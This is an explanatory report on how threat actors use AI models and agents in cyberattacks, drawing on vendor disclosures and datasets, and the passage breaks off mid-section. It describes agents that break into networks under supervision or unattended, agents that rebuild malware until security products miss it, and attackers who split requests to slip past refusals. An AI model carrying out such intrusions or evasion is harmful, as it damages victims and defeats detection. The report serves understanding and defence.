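# How attackers use general-purpose AI models in cyberattacks, and how the work is divided between model and human operator

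## What happens in a cyberattack, and where can an AI model take part?

A cyberattack is an attempt to get into other people's computers without permission, usually to steal, spy or stop the computers working. The person or group behind it, whether criminal, political or working for a state, is called the threat actor. Since at least 2023, threat actors have done parts of this work with general-purpose AI models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are built for many uses rather than for hacking. How much of an attack such a model can take over depends on the tasks involved, many of which are more ordinary than the word "hacking" suggests.

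Security staff often describe attacks using ATT&CK, a public catalog of attacker behavior that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. It sorts what attackers do into 15 goals, from reconnaissance (gathering information to plan with) through initial access (getting into the network) to impact (manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data). A single invented case can illustrate most of these goals.

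### One intrusion from start to finish

Norland Freight is an imaginary trucking company with 400 employees. A criminal group picks it from a list of firms that earn enough to pay a ransom and lose money every hour their trucks stand still. Someone in the group then does reconnaissance by reading Norland's website, job ads and employees' public profiles, and learns what software the company runs and who in accounts pays the suppliers.

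Next the group prepares its attack infrastructure, which is the servers, domains, phishing sites, malware and control channels that the attack runs on. It rents servers under false names, registers a web address that resembles a supplier's, builds a copy of a login page, and writes or buys malware, which someone has to test against common antivirus products.

First access takes a few minutes. An accounts clerk gets a plausible email about an invoice, follows the link and types her password into the false page. The group could instead have used an exploit, which is code or input that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. Norland's attackers don't need a zero-day, which is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it.

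The clerk's computer holds little of value. The group puts malware on it and sends instructions through a command-and-control channel, the link between an attacker and the machines he has compromised. The group then looks for other computers, passwords and accounts with wider rights. Moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network is called lateral movement, and here it takes nine days. By then the group can reach payroll, the backups and the system used to direct drivers. It steals copies of contracts and personnel files and encrypts the originals, which stops the trucks.

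To turn this into money, the attackers still have to send a ransom note, negotiate, and get the cryptocurrency payment laundered. An intelligence service might take every step up to and including the copying, then do nothing visible. It would read Norland's shipping records for a year, and its analysts would write reports about military cargo.

Real attacks are less orderly. The indictment *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (Grand Jury for the District of Columbia, 2018) alleges that Russian military intelligence officers entered the network of a Democratic Party campaign committee around April 12, 2016, with an employee's stolen password. They did not set up a relay computer to hide their traffic until a week later, and by then they had already entered the party's national committee network with the password of someone who had access to both. In June, after a security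 company had begun shutting them out, they went back to preparation and registered a new lookalike domain. They also spent more than seven hours trying and failing to reach malware that the company had disabled. The stages are best understood as kinds of work that recur and can overlap.

### Who used to do each job

The same indictment describes in unusual detail how the staff divided the work. One department of Russia's Unit 26165 sent the deceptive emails and broke into accounts and networks. In another, one officer developed and customized the malware, a second helped test it, and a third monitored it on the victims' machines. A separate unit helped release the stolen documents, and one of its departments maintained servers and social media accounts.

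Prosecutors describe a similar division of labor in Chinese state hacking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* alleges that three state security officers managed hackers and linguists at a front company, where one hacker wrote malware, broke into systems and supervised colleagues. China has also bought hacking from contractors. One of them, i-Soon, charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

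More is public about criminals because of a leak. In early 2022 a Ukrainian researcher published almost two years of internal chats from Conti, a gang that made its money from ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays). Krebs on Security (2022) found in the logs separate departments for coders, testers, server administrators, reverse engineers (who take software apart to find weaknesses) and the hackers who entered victims' networks. A manager counted 62 employees in July 2021, mostly low-level coders and testers, and 87 by the end of that month. Most earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month. The Nightly's *Conti leaks* describes an intelligence analyst who looked for targets at the start of an attack and two negotiators who haggled with victims at the end, while a support team told the negotiators how much to ask.

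The daily work was dull. One employee told another that he would have to retest the malware about every four hours, because Microsoft updated Windows' built-in antivirus about that often. Several times a week someone pleaded for money to renew servers and domains. Once the gang forgot to pay for a domain and probably lost control of the infected machines that depended on it. *Money Over Morals* (2023), an academic study of 168,624 of the leaked messages, concludes that ransomware operations center on the mundane tasks of running infrastructure, and that the most important people in Conti were the managers who coordinated work and approved payments.

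Many gangs divide the labor further. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) explains that the ransomware's owners lease it to "affiliates," who break into networks, deploy the malware and negotiate, and who work on commission. This arrangement needs rules about who decides what. After an attack on an American fuel pipeline in May 2021 drew threats from President Biden, the gang REvil announced that its affiliates must get approval for every future target. This requirement is an example of an approval point, a step at which the operation waits for a person's decision, and gangs were using approval points with human subordinates before AI agents were available.

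### Models, agents and scaffolding

A general-purpose model learns patterns from large amounts of text, code and images, and produces new text or code in response to what a user gives it. Because the model does nothing else by itself, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review backed by more than 30 countries, distinguishes it from the system around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and other parts. Companies that run their models on their own servers can see what users ask and can close accounts. They can't do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files and run it without the developer's oversight.

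An agent is a model that has tools and a goal, and acts in repeated steps without a prompt for each one. Software called scaffolding gives the model tools and memory and selects the next task. In a typical cycle, the model proposes an action, the scaffolding carries it out on a computer and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to propose the next action. The model interacts with the outside world only through the scaffolding, so whoever builds the scaffolding decides what the agent can access and whether it must wait for a person before certain steps.

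The Conti gang's recruitment suggests that a tool for writing and fixing ordinary software can help with attacks because many of the tasks are the same. *Money Over Morals* links the gang to job advertisements for C++ programmers, web developers, Windows administrators, data analysts and user interface designers. The gang also recruited on ordinary Russian job sites, and some of the people it hired didn't know what their employer did. They could do the work without knowing because each task was normal on its own. For example, the same code can copy a folder to a remote server for backup or for theft, depending on whose folder it is.

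An intruder in an unfamiliar network also works much like a programmer, trying something, reading the error message and trying again. AI developers have trained models to do this at length in programming. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) lists interpreting error messages and refused access among the tasks attackers ask models to help with once the attackers are inside a network.

Some attack work is more specialized, above all finding new flaws and writing exploits for them. This work also has lawful uses, since companies pay testers to break into their networks and report how they did it. A model that is useless to attackers would probably be useless to these testers too. Developers train models to refuse malicious requests, but refusal depends on the purpose being visible, and an attacker can hide it by asking for one innocent-looking piece at a time.

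### Three levels of delegation

"AI-powered attack" can mean that a criminal used a model to translate an email, or that software broke into a company without human supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes assisting with an attack from executing one, as TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* points out. This distinction is useful, but a model can execute much of an attack while a person still makes the main decisions, so it helps to use three levels instead of two.

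The lowest is **assistance**: the model advises or writes code, and a person carries out the attack. In the Norland case, a member of the group has a model polish the email about the invoice, asks it why a rented server keeps dropping connections, and later has it summarize the stolen contracts. People still enter the network, move through it and decide what to take. Microsoft reported in March 2026 that most malicious use was of this kind. Attackers used models mainly to produce text, code or media, and people kept control of objectives, targeting and deployment. Microsoft had seen early experiments with agents but no large-scale use.

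In **supervised execution**, the model acts on real systems while an operator, the person directing the attack as it runs, sets targets and approves certain steps. For example, the operator gives an agent Norland's name. The agent does the reconnaissance, tries the clerk's password, explores the network and reports that it can reach the dispatch system. The operator tells it to go ahead, then reviews and approves what it proposes to copy. The espionage campaign that became public in November 2025 is a real case. Its operators had an AI coding tool do most of the work against about 30 companies and government organizations, according to Briefly's *AI agents can't pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks*. Supervised execution includes both an operator who approves fifty steps and one who approves two, though the second can run many more attacks at once.

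At the highest level, **unattended operation**, the model goes from target to compromise with no person acting during the run. For example, someone sets the agent to attack Norland in the evening and finds in the morning that it controls the dispatch system. The definition covers only the period from the start of the run to the compromise. People still build the scaffolding, pay for the servers and choose the goal beforehand, and they may conduct the ransom negotiation by hand afterwards.

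One attack can also mix levels. For example, a model might search for weak targets unattended, then carry out the break-in with a person directing every step. The level doesn't determine how dangerous an attack is. A skilled team with a zero-day and a model that only assists could do Norland far more harm than a clumsy agent running alone.

### The first disclosures, February 2024

The earliest public cases are at the lowest level. On February 14, 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported finding five state-linked groups using OpenAI's models, and OpenAI closed the accounts. The details below describe the models and habits of 2023, not those of today.

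Microsoft links the group it calls Forest Blizzard to Unit 26165, the same unit that appears in the 2018 indictment. The group researched satellite communications and radar, and wanted help with basic scripts for tasks such as handling files. The North Korean group Emerald Sleet looked for experts on North Korea, drafted text that it probably meant for phishing emails to them, and asked about publicly known software flaws. The Iranian group Crimson Sandstorm generated phishing emails, including one that posed as a message from an international development agency, and sought code to help it avoid detection.

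The other two groups were Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon, which the FBI links to the contractor i-Soon, used models for scripts, translation and research into security tools. Salmon Typhoon translated technical papers and used the model like a search engine to ask about intelligence agencies and prominent people. The model refused when the group asked for code with a possibly malicious purpose.

Several of these requests match the jobs of linguist, target analyst and junior coder on the older staff lists. Microsoft called AI "another productivity tool" for attackers and said its research with OpenAI had found no significant attacks that used the models the two companies monitored closely. That finding did not cover models that neither company could observe. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI said the activity was consistent with its earlier tests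 of GPT-4, which had found "only limited, incremental capabilities" for such tasks beyond what public tools without AI offered. This comparison measures uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the best alternative available.

Attackers have since begun using AI models in live operations. The campaigns that MITRE's *Updates* (2026) added to ATT&CK in October 2026 include an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

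## What do attackers use AI models for, and how is it known?

Attackers mostly use AI models to prepare attacks, by having them write malware, disguise it and draft deceptive messages. They use models much less inside a victim's network, although the share of use there seems to be growing. The evidence for both claims is patchy because the people who supply it each see only part of an operation, and many of them work for companies that sell AI or security.

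### Where the evidence comes from

Suppose the gang that attacked Norland Freight used a commercial model throughout. The company that runs the model has logs showing the request to polish the invoice email and the malware code that the model wrote. If the gang used the model as an agent, the logs also contain each action the model proposed and each result the scaffolding sent back. These logs are likely to be the most detailed record anyone has of the model's share of the work.

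But the record covers only what happens on the AI company's own service. If someone in the gang copies the malware to his own computer, the company doesn't learn whether he used it, whether it worked or whom it hurt. The company also can't see what the gang does with a competitor's model or an open-weight one, and it can only study the accounts it has recognized as malicious.

The maker of the scaffolding may also have logs, and these can cover many models. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes 230,935 sessions that the Spanish company Alias Robotics collected over fourteen months through its open-source agent software for security work. Users ran the software with models under 4,187 names, so any single AI company would have seen only part of the activity. An automatic rule labeled 20.1% of the prompts as showing an attacker's intent. Paid testers and people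 practicing in labs use the same software and type much the same things, so this figure can't show how many users were criminals.

Researchers sometimes find attackers' own files on servers that the attackers accidentally left open to the internet. Such a server can hold the scaffolding, saved conversations with the model and stolen data, so researchers can connect what the operator asked for with what happened to the victim. They often can't do this from an AI company's logs. These finds depend on luck and careless attackers, so they probably exclude the most disciplined groups. An attacker may also have used other servers, and the files don't record what he did by hand on a different machine.

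Investigators at the victim can establish which accounts the intruder used, which machines he reached and what he copied, and they are usually the only people who can measure the damage. They have much more trouble telling whether a person or a model issued a given command, because it leaves the same trace either way. The security company Vectra AI discusses an AI-assisted intrusion in which the attackers used real credentials and the cloud provider's standard services, so the logs recorded every action as legitimate. Microsoft has said that in one intrusion it could not tell the operator's work from the model's. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the American telecom company's annual report on data breaches, raises the question of whether victims would notice attackers' use of AI at all.

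Malware can carry traces of a model as well. The clearest case is malware that contacts a model while it runs. More often, analysts see comments or a coding style that look AI-written and infer that a model wrote the code. This inference gets weaker as more ordinary programmers use AI, because attackers copy their code. Attackers can also delete the comments in seconds. Even when analysts are certain that a model wrote the malware, they may not know how an attack with it would be run. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Juan Carlos Munera, 2026) recounts that Verizon's timeline of the year includes VoidLink, a malware framework that an AI agent wrote in six days, but this doesn't establish who or what would operate VoidLink during an attack.

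The final source of evidence is what attackers say about their own work. A criminal who says that AI ran his whole operation may be advertising a service or trying to impress his peers, so a boast is weak evidence by itself. Large numbers of ordinary conversations are more useful. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years. They found plenty of interest in AI but much less change in what people did. Criminals who already had skills used models for generic programming, instead of copying code from websites or looking up syntax. The larger effects were in trades that were already highly automated, such as running fake social media accounts, manipulating search results and some romance scams. Most adopters used mainstream products, and few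 used models built for crime.

The forum evidence is also incomplete. Hughes and colleagues deliberately studied the everyday criminal underground, not intelligence services or serious organized crime, which don't discuss their methods on public forums.

### What 832 banned accounts did with Claude

In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an unusually large analysis of its own logs. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarized each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalog. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 distinct techniques and all 14 attacker goals the catalog listed at the time.

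| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or interfering with security software | about 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The main finding in this table is that many more accounts worked on malware (560 of 832) than on lateral movement (54). The later stages make up an even smaller share of observations than of accounts. Lateral movement, gaining wider access rights, getting data out and doing damage together made up 8.7% of the observations Anthropic recorded.

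These figures don't measure how much attackers delegated to the model. The 69% didn't necessarily use it only for assistance, and the 6.5% didn't necessarily let it act on its own in a network. Verizon, which published an earlier version of the data covering 793 accounts, explains that Anthropic counted a technique whether Claude wrote code for it or carried it out as an agent. So an account recorded as collecting data from a compromised machine may have used Claude to collect the data, or only to write a program that would do so later. The type of product doesn't separate the two cases either, because about 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and most of those apparently used it to build things.

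The low figure on lateral movement also has several possible explanations. Attackers may prefer existing tools for it, or a person may do it because mistakes inside a network can have serious consequences. Anthropic may also have banned some accounts before they reached that stage. The logs don't show which explanation matters most.

Verizon counted how many known pieces of malware and attack tools use each technique. The median technique in the Anthropic data was used by 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale methods that defenders already know how to detect, though it warned that this assessment could soon be out of date. The count covers only techniques that MITRE has cataloged, so it would miss a completely new one.

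Over the year, attackers' use of Claude shifted slightly toward the later stages of an attack. Guru and colleagues report that between the first six months and the second, capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while searching for accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data out of it by 6.2%. The typical account used Claude for 16 techniques in each half.

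### How Anthropic scores risk

The most widely quotable result concerns risk. In the first half of the period, 33% of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher, and in the second half 56% did. What this means depends on how Anthropic calculates the score, which runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points)** covers how clear the person's malicious intent is, how technically sophisticated he seems, how he tries to avoid detection, and any outside intelligence about him.
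- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points)** covers how far the model could enable the harm the person asked for. Access through Claude Code or directly through software earns more points than the chat window, because it makes automation easier.
- **Impact (up to 30 points)** covers the actual or potential consequences, as Anthropic's automatic classifiers and human investigators judge them.

Anthropic adds the three numbers. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply them, so the result is zero if any one of them is zero. The reasoning is that an attack can't succeed without an attacker who wants to do harm, a weakness he can use, and something of value to damage.

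Guru and colleagues add the scores for threat, vulnerability and impact instead of multiplying them, because they want to decide which cases deserve attention and multiplying would let a single zero hide some that do. One of their examples is a beginner with no malicious intent who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally creates an exploit that spreads by itself. If he scored 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact (invented numbers), his total would be 50, enough for someone to look at the case, but multiplying would give 0. Their other example is a criminal who has built working malware but, as far as anyone knows, hasn't used it yet. With multiplication, a zero for impact would hide his case until the malware harmed someone.

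Addition makes sense for an alarm system, but the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. An account can reach a middling total even if its user hasn't broken into anything. The rise from 33% to 56% therefore means that the accounts looked more worrying to Anthropic, but it doesn't show that more attacks succeeded.

The increase is also mostly a move from low to medium. According to Verizon, fewer than 1% of the accounts in the earlier version of the data were rated high or critical. The share rated medium or higher rose from a third to over half, so the line between low and medium must run close to the middle of the group, where a fairly small change in scores can move many accounts across it.

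The way Anthropic selected and measured the accounts creates further problems. It chose the 832 accounts from those it had banned because their activity was detailed enough to map, so people who asked two careful questions and left would rarely appear. The study treats each account as one actor, although one person can open several accounts and a gang can share one. All the accounts used Claude, and people who chose another company's model or an open-weight one may have behaved differently. Anthropic's detection also improved during the year, which Guru and colleagues accept may explain part of the increase. If investigators get better at spotting work inside networks, more of it will appear in the data even if attackers do it no more often.

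Part of the scoring is also circular, because Claude grades each person's technical sophistication from their prompts and use of tools. To test how much this matters, Guru and colleagues removed the grade and ranked the accounts again. The top six stayed in the same order, and the full ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical). The test doesn't cover the other parts of the score, many of which also come from Anthropic's own classifiers and staff.

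The link between lateral movement and risk may come partly from how risk is scored. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique distinguished high-risk accounts as well. But Guru and colleagues also say lateral movement is among the activities their scoring weights most heavily.

The number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk score, a result that is easier to accept because it contradicts what security teams usually assume. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, puts the average at about 16 techniques for the least skilled users and about 20 for the most skilled. The operator behind the espionage campaign of November 2025 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts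 used more than that. The campaign stood out for its scaffolding, which let Claude carry out one stage after another, and ATT&CK had no category for this when Anthropic did the mapping. The 13,873 observations are therefore a fairly good count of the techniques used in attacks, but they provide little information about who was combining them.

### A ledger of published cases

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a different kind of dataset that can help in studying who did the work. It is a public list of cyberattacks in which someone has reported, or credibly suspects, that the attackers used AI. Each entry is one operation that an AI company, a security firm, a government or the press has described. The security writer Daniel Miessler explains in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026) that he built the list to find out how much attackers use AI.

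On November 17, 2026, the ledger held 289 cases. In 197 of them the AI assisted a human, in 67 it worked semi-autonomously, and in 25 it ran the attack on its own. The ledger combines the last two groups as cases in which AI "did attack work," and these have become much more common:

| Year | Cases | AI assisted a human | AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
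| 2025 | 80 | 67 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 98 | 79 (45%) |

The number of assistance cases rose by about half between 2025 and 2026, while the number in which AI did attack work rose sixfold. A general increase in reporting can't easily explain all of that difference, because it should raise both numbers. Selective reporting could still explain some of it. By 2026, publishers had good reason to write up an agent breaking into a company and skip a criminal using a chatbot to fix his code, which was no longer news.

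The ledger also grades the evidence of AI use, rating 146 cases as "confirmed." In these, the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI and has direct evidence, such as logs, recovered prompts or malware that calls a model. Another 110 cases are "strong," which means that a credible organization infers AI use from traces such as AI-written code. The remaining 33 are "suspected" and include cases that depend on an attacker's own claim.

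These grades cover whether the attackers used AI, not how much of the attack the AI ran, which has a separate label and is often harder to judge. A company can confirm AI use by finding an attacker's prompts in its logs, but the division of labor remains that company's interpretation. Outside checks are also rare. Of the 289 cases, 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that the incident database it analyzes, the AI Incident Database, has some sampling bias because it relies on voluntary submissions.

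What counts as a case also affects the totals. The ledger includes fraud with deepfakes, meaning faked voices, faces or video. All five of its 2023 cases are deepfake fraud, including a faked kidnapping call and loan applications in Hong Kong. Later entries include a romance scam that used AI-generated pictures of Brad Pitt. Many of these cases involve no network intrusion and no general-purpose model writing code, so they have little to do with how hackers divide work between themselves and a model. They also count as assistance, which makes the early years look more uniformly human-run than a list of network intrusions might.

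Counting by operation can also give a single disclosure a lot of weight. The five state-linked groups that Microsoft and OpenAI jointly described in February 2024 count as five entries, almost a fifth of that year's cases. Miessler acknowledges that the ledger has missed some cases and gotten others wrong. Its main limitation is that it covers only published reports, so it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed or wrote about.

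### What neither dataset can measure

The two datasets give similar figures by coincidence. In Anthropic's data, 69% of the accounts developed malware or other capabilities, and about two-thirds of the ledger's cases are classified as assistance. The first figure is based on what people asked for, while the second is based on how publishers characterized whole operations. An attacker who had an agent write malware and then run it would count toward the 69% in Anthropic's study, but would be counted in the ledger as attack work rather than assistance.

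The two sources agree more meaningfully about direction. Anthropic's accounts moved toward work inside networks, and the ledger's cases moved toward AI doing the attacking. Because the methods are so different, this agreement makes a real shift more likely. The sources aren't fully independent, however, since a case Anthropic publishes from its logs can also appear in the ledger. Both trends also depend on people looking harder for AI in attacks than they did a year earlier.

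Neither dataset can show what share of all cyberattacks involve AI. Measuring that would require a representative sample of attacks and a reliable way to detect AI use in each one. Verizon's 2026 edition alone covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, and the ledger has 289 cases from almost four years. Dividing one number by the other would not give the share, because most of the 22,000 victims would have had no way to tell whether the attackers used AI.

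The other large gap is in knowing whether attacks succeed. Anthropic sees requests but often can't follow them to a victim, and the ledger lists failed attempts alongside serious breaches. Neither can measure uplift, because neither has a comparison group without AI. Verizon made one rough comparison of this kind. Phishing made up 44% of the help Anthropic's users sought with getting into networks, the largest category, but the share of breaches in Verizon's victim data that began with phishing has barely changed in several years. Better-written emails may not be fooling more employees, at least at the organizations Verizon covers. Fraud against private individuals, which Verizon doesn't measure, could look quite different.

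### Who gains from alarm?

Almost everyone who publishes this evidence has a stake in it. Security firms sell protection against the attacks they describe. AI companies benefit if people think their models are powerful, and a company that reports catching a spy ring also advertises its safeguards. Hughes and colleagues argue that security providers' reports are far from objective, since the firms have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major trend. They use the term "criti-hype" for warnings that exaggerate a technology's power, and argue that such warnings attract investors and encourage regulation that only large companies can afford to follow.

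Coverage of Verizon's report shows how this can happen without anyone inventing a number. The report found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, with or without AI. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), gave that figure and, in the same sentence, said AI was accelerating attacks "from months to hours." Within days, the headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) linked 31% of breaches to AI-assisted attacks, as did *Verizon DBIR* from the security news site Hackread. The report's section on attackers' use of AI makes no such link and is mostly calm in tone, although the report's timeline calls VoidLink "a point of no return for automated threat development."

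Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports IBM's finding that attackers used AI in one in four breaches over the past year. This figure also warrants caution, partly because IBM sells security services, but mainly because any such estimate depends on investigators recognizing AI use in each breach, which they often can't do.

Still, a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a finding false, and companies also have reasons not to exaggerate. Verizon sells security services too, but its analysis plays down the novelty of AI-assisted attacks. Anthropic's study describes criminals using Anthropic's own product, which could reflect badly on the company, and it includes many unexciting results, such as the 6.5% for lateral movement. Any exaggeration tends to be in the framing. Anthropic's summary lists as its first conclusion that "malicious actors are using AI in ways that make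 them more dangerous." Further down, the claim becomes that the company found evidence "consistent with" this, which better describes what a study of banned accounts can establish.

The counts are therefore more trustworthy than the adjectives around them, but outsiders can't check the counts either. Anthropic anonymized its accounts, and AI companies generally keep the underlying logs private. The forum study by Hughes and colleagues is a valuable complement to vendor reports because its material comes from the criminals themselves. However, it appeared in March 2026, and most of the ledger's cases of AI doing attack work date from that year, so attackers' use of AI may have changed since.

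## How are models used to build, deploy and repair attack infrastructure?

Attackers use models to write and debug tools, set up domains and servers, check that everything still works, and replace what defenders block. In most published cases, a person directs each task. In one Russian espionage operation, however, AI agents detected when security products recognized the group's malware and rebuilt it by themselves.

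### Writing and debugging the tools

Much of what attackers ask for is ordinary programming help, which is consistent with the finding that 69% of banned Claude accounts were used to develop malware or other capabilities. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week to fix its code and do research. Another Chinese group gave Gemini the documentation of open-source tools and asked for explanations, and an Iranian group used it to debug malicious tools. Gemini explained and corrected code, while people decided what to build and used it.

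Models also write larger parts of a tool. COINBAIT is a set of phishing pages that imitates a large cryptocurrency exchange and records the passwords victims enter. Its makers probably built it with Lovable, a commercial service that turns written descriptions into working websites. Google Threat Intelligence Group inferred this partly from Lovable software components in the pages, which are better evidence than a coding style that looks AI-written.

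Some attackers pad malware with harmless code to make it look like routine administrative software. Google Threat Intelligence Group, in the May 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, attributes large amounts of such filler in two malware families used against Ukrainian organizations to a model. One family checks the computer's daylight saving time setting in 32 places, and the other has code comments that label blocks as unused. A person would find this filler tedious to write.

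A model can also build tools in the middle of an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a French-speaking political hacker who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks that spring. In one session, he used Claude to write an exploit, build a test setup for it and debug it. The exploit worked against at least four websites. On another victim's site, he found a way to upload files and made a backdoor for it on the spot. He chose the victims and directed the work, but he didn't need to have the right tool ready beforehand.

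### Setting up domains and servers

The Chinese group APT27 used Gemini to speed up development of a program for managing a fleet of internet-connected devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded from the program's settings that it was probably meant for a relay network, which passes an attacker's traffic through other people's devices to hide its origin. There is no sign that Gemini also ran the network.

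Agents have also run attack infrastructure themselves. In the second quarter of 2026, a financially motivated attacker broke into an organization's cloud account and set up agents there to scan other systems for weaknesses and collect passwords and access keys. According to CyberInsider, the attacker provided a prompt and instruction files, and the agents then managed the scans, fixed errors and changed network addresses without continuous human input. They stole thousands of credentials belonging to third parties. Their traffic could pass for legitimate activity because it came from the victim's cloud account.

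Accounts differ on which part of the operation took under six hours. CyberInsider applies the figure to building and launching the operation, while The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) applies it to the whole campaign. In both accounts, setup took less than six hours and little of the attacker's own time.

Attackers also need infrastructure that keeps running while they are away. A team of Chinese-speaking operators that Anthropic tracks as GTG-10007 had 13 agents that collected American military documents, contract notices and other material from public websites on a schedule. Other software summarized and scored what the agents found in the style of an intelligence report. The team saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so a new session could continue where the last one had stopped.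 The operators mostly developed the system and used its output, but they also worked directly on some break-ins.

### GTG-20006: malware that agents repair

The fullest published account of agents maintaining attack infrastructure is about a group Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including government ministries, embassies, think tanks and drone manufacturers.

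The group's toolkit included two families of Windows malware, software for breaking into phones, a program that stole passwords saved in browsers, a phishing platform and a console for managing hijacked accounts. The group managed and modified all of these with AI-driven workflows, meaning recurring jobs that an agent carries out by following written instructions.

Agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. When one did, the agents changed the malware, rebuilt it and checked again. They were designed to repeat this until none of the products they tested against detected it. The new version then went onto disposable servers, ready for use against victims. No person had to notice the detection, work out what had caused it or write the replacement.

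Other workflows researched and registered domains, configured phishing mail servers, sent the emails, and watched the command-and-control channels for signs that a victim's machine had been compromised. Anthropic reports that the person behind these workflows stepped in mainly to refine their standing instructions. This differs from operating the tools because one correction applies to every later run. For example, if the agents kept sorting stolen mail badly, the operator could correct the instructions once.

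People were more involved in other parts of the operation. Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords and moved through networks "under the actor's direction," so this part was supervised execution. The group's human members presumably also chose to focus on drone technology and Ukrainian officials, since that choice reflects an intelligence service's interests.

The group copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. It compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to servers that offered them malware. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority.

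It's hard to say how much of this success depended on the repair process. Anthropic gives no figures for how many times the agents rebuilt a tool, how long each round took or how often a rebuilt version worked against a real victim. The group got into cloud email mainly by abusing legitimate sign-in procedures, so much of the mail theft may not have needed undetected malware.

### Why rebuilding shifts the cost to defenders

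Security products recognize known malware by its signature, a pattern found in earlier samples. The simplest kind is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. When a security vendor finds new malware, it can send the signature to every customer, and the attacker's tool stops working in many places at once. The attacker then has to pay someone to rebuild it, and the time this takes is part of how signatures protect computers.

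Suppose a spying tool works for 10 days before security products recognize it, and a programmer then needs 20 days to rebuild it. (These numbers are invented.) The tool is usable for 10 of every 30 days, or a third of the time. If agents can rebuild it in one day, it is usable for 10 of every 11 days, or about 91% of the time. The defenders also have to find and block a new version every 11 days instead of every 30, though their work hasn't become easier.

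The same reasoning applies to lists of blocked domains and servers, if agents can register and configure replacements. Some of GTG-20006's malware was also designed to freeze security updates on the victim's machine, so that defenders' new signatures would never reach it.

Anthropic concludes, with the important qualification "at least in theory," that capable attackers can now get past traditional detection faster than defenders can develop it. The security firm ReversingLabs received five versions of one of the group's programs in 25 days, each with a different hash. A list of known hashes would have missed every new version. But when the firm used fuzzy hashing, which gives similar files similar fingerprints, it found that the five versions were only two variants of the code. ReversingLabs says it had classified the malware weeks before Anthropic's report, and that it can't tell from its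 data whether AI produced the new versions.

The rebuilding therefore seems to have defeated exact matching much more thoroughly than it defeated looser comparison. Defenses that don't depend on recognizing a file should work better still. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) points out that attackers still have to get in, move through the network and send data out through channels that defenders can observe. A rebuilt password stealer still has to read the stored passwords, whatever its file looks like. Security software can watch for that behavior, and a company can limit the damage by fixing known flaws promptly and using sign-in methods that don't rely on a password alone.

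Watching behavior can produce false alarms because ordinary employees now use agents too. Sophos reports in *When AI agents look like attackers* that legitimate programming agents set off rules written to catch intruders, because they install software and try one approach after another when something fails. A security team that loosens its rules to reduce these false alarms may let a real attacker through.

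### STAC6994: a testing lab with a dozen agents

Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a threat actor, which the company calls STAC6994, that used agents to test whether malware could get past endpoint security software. This software runs on individual computers and looks for suspicious files and actions.

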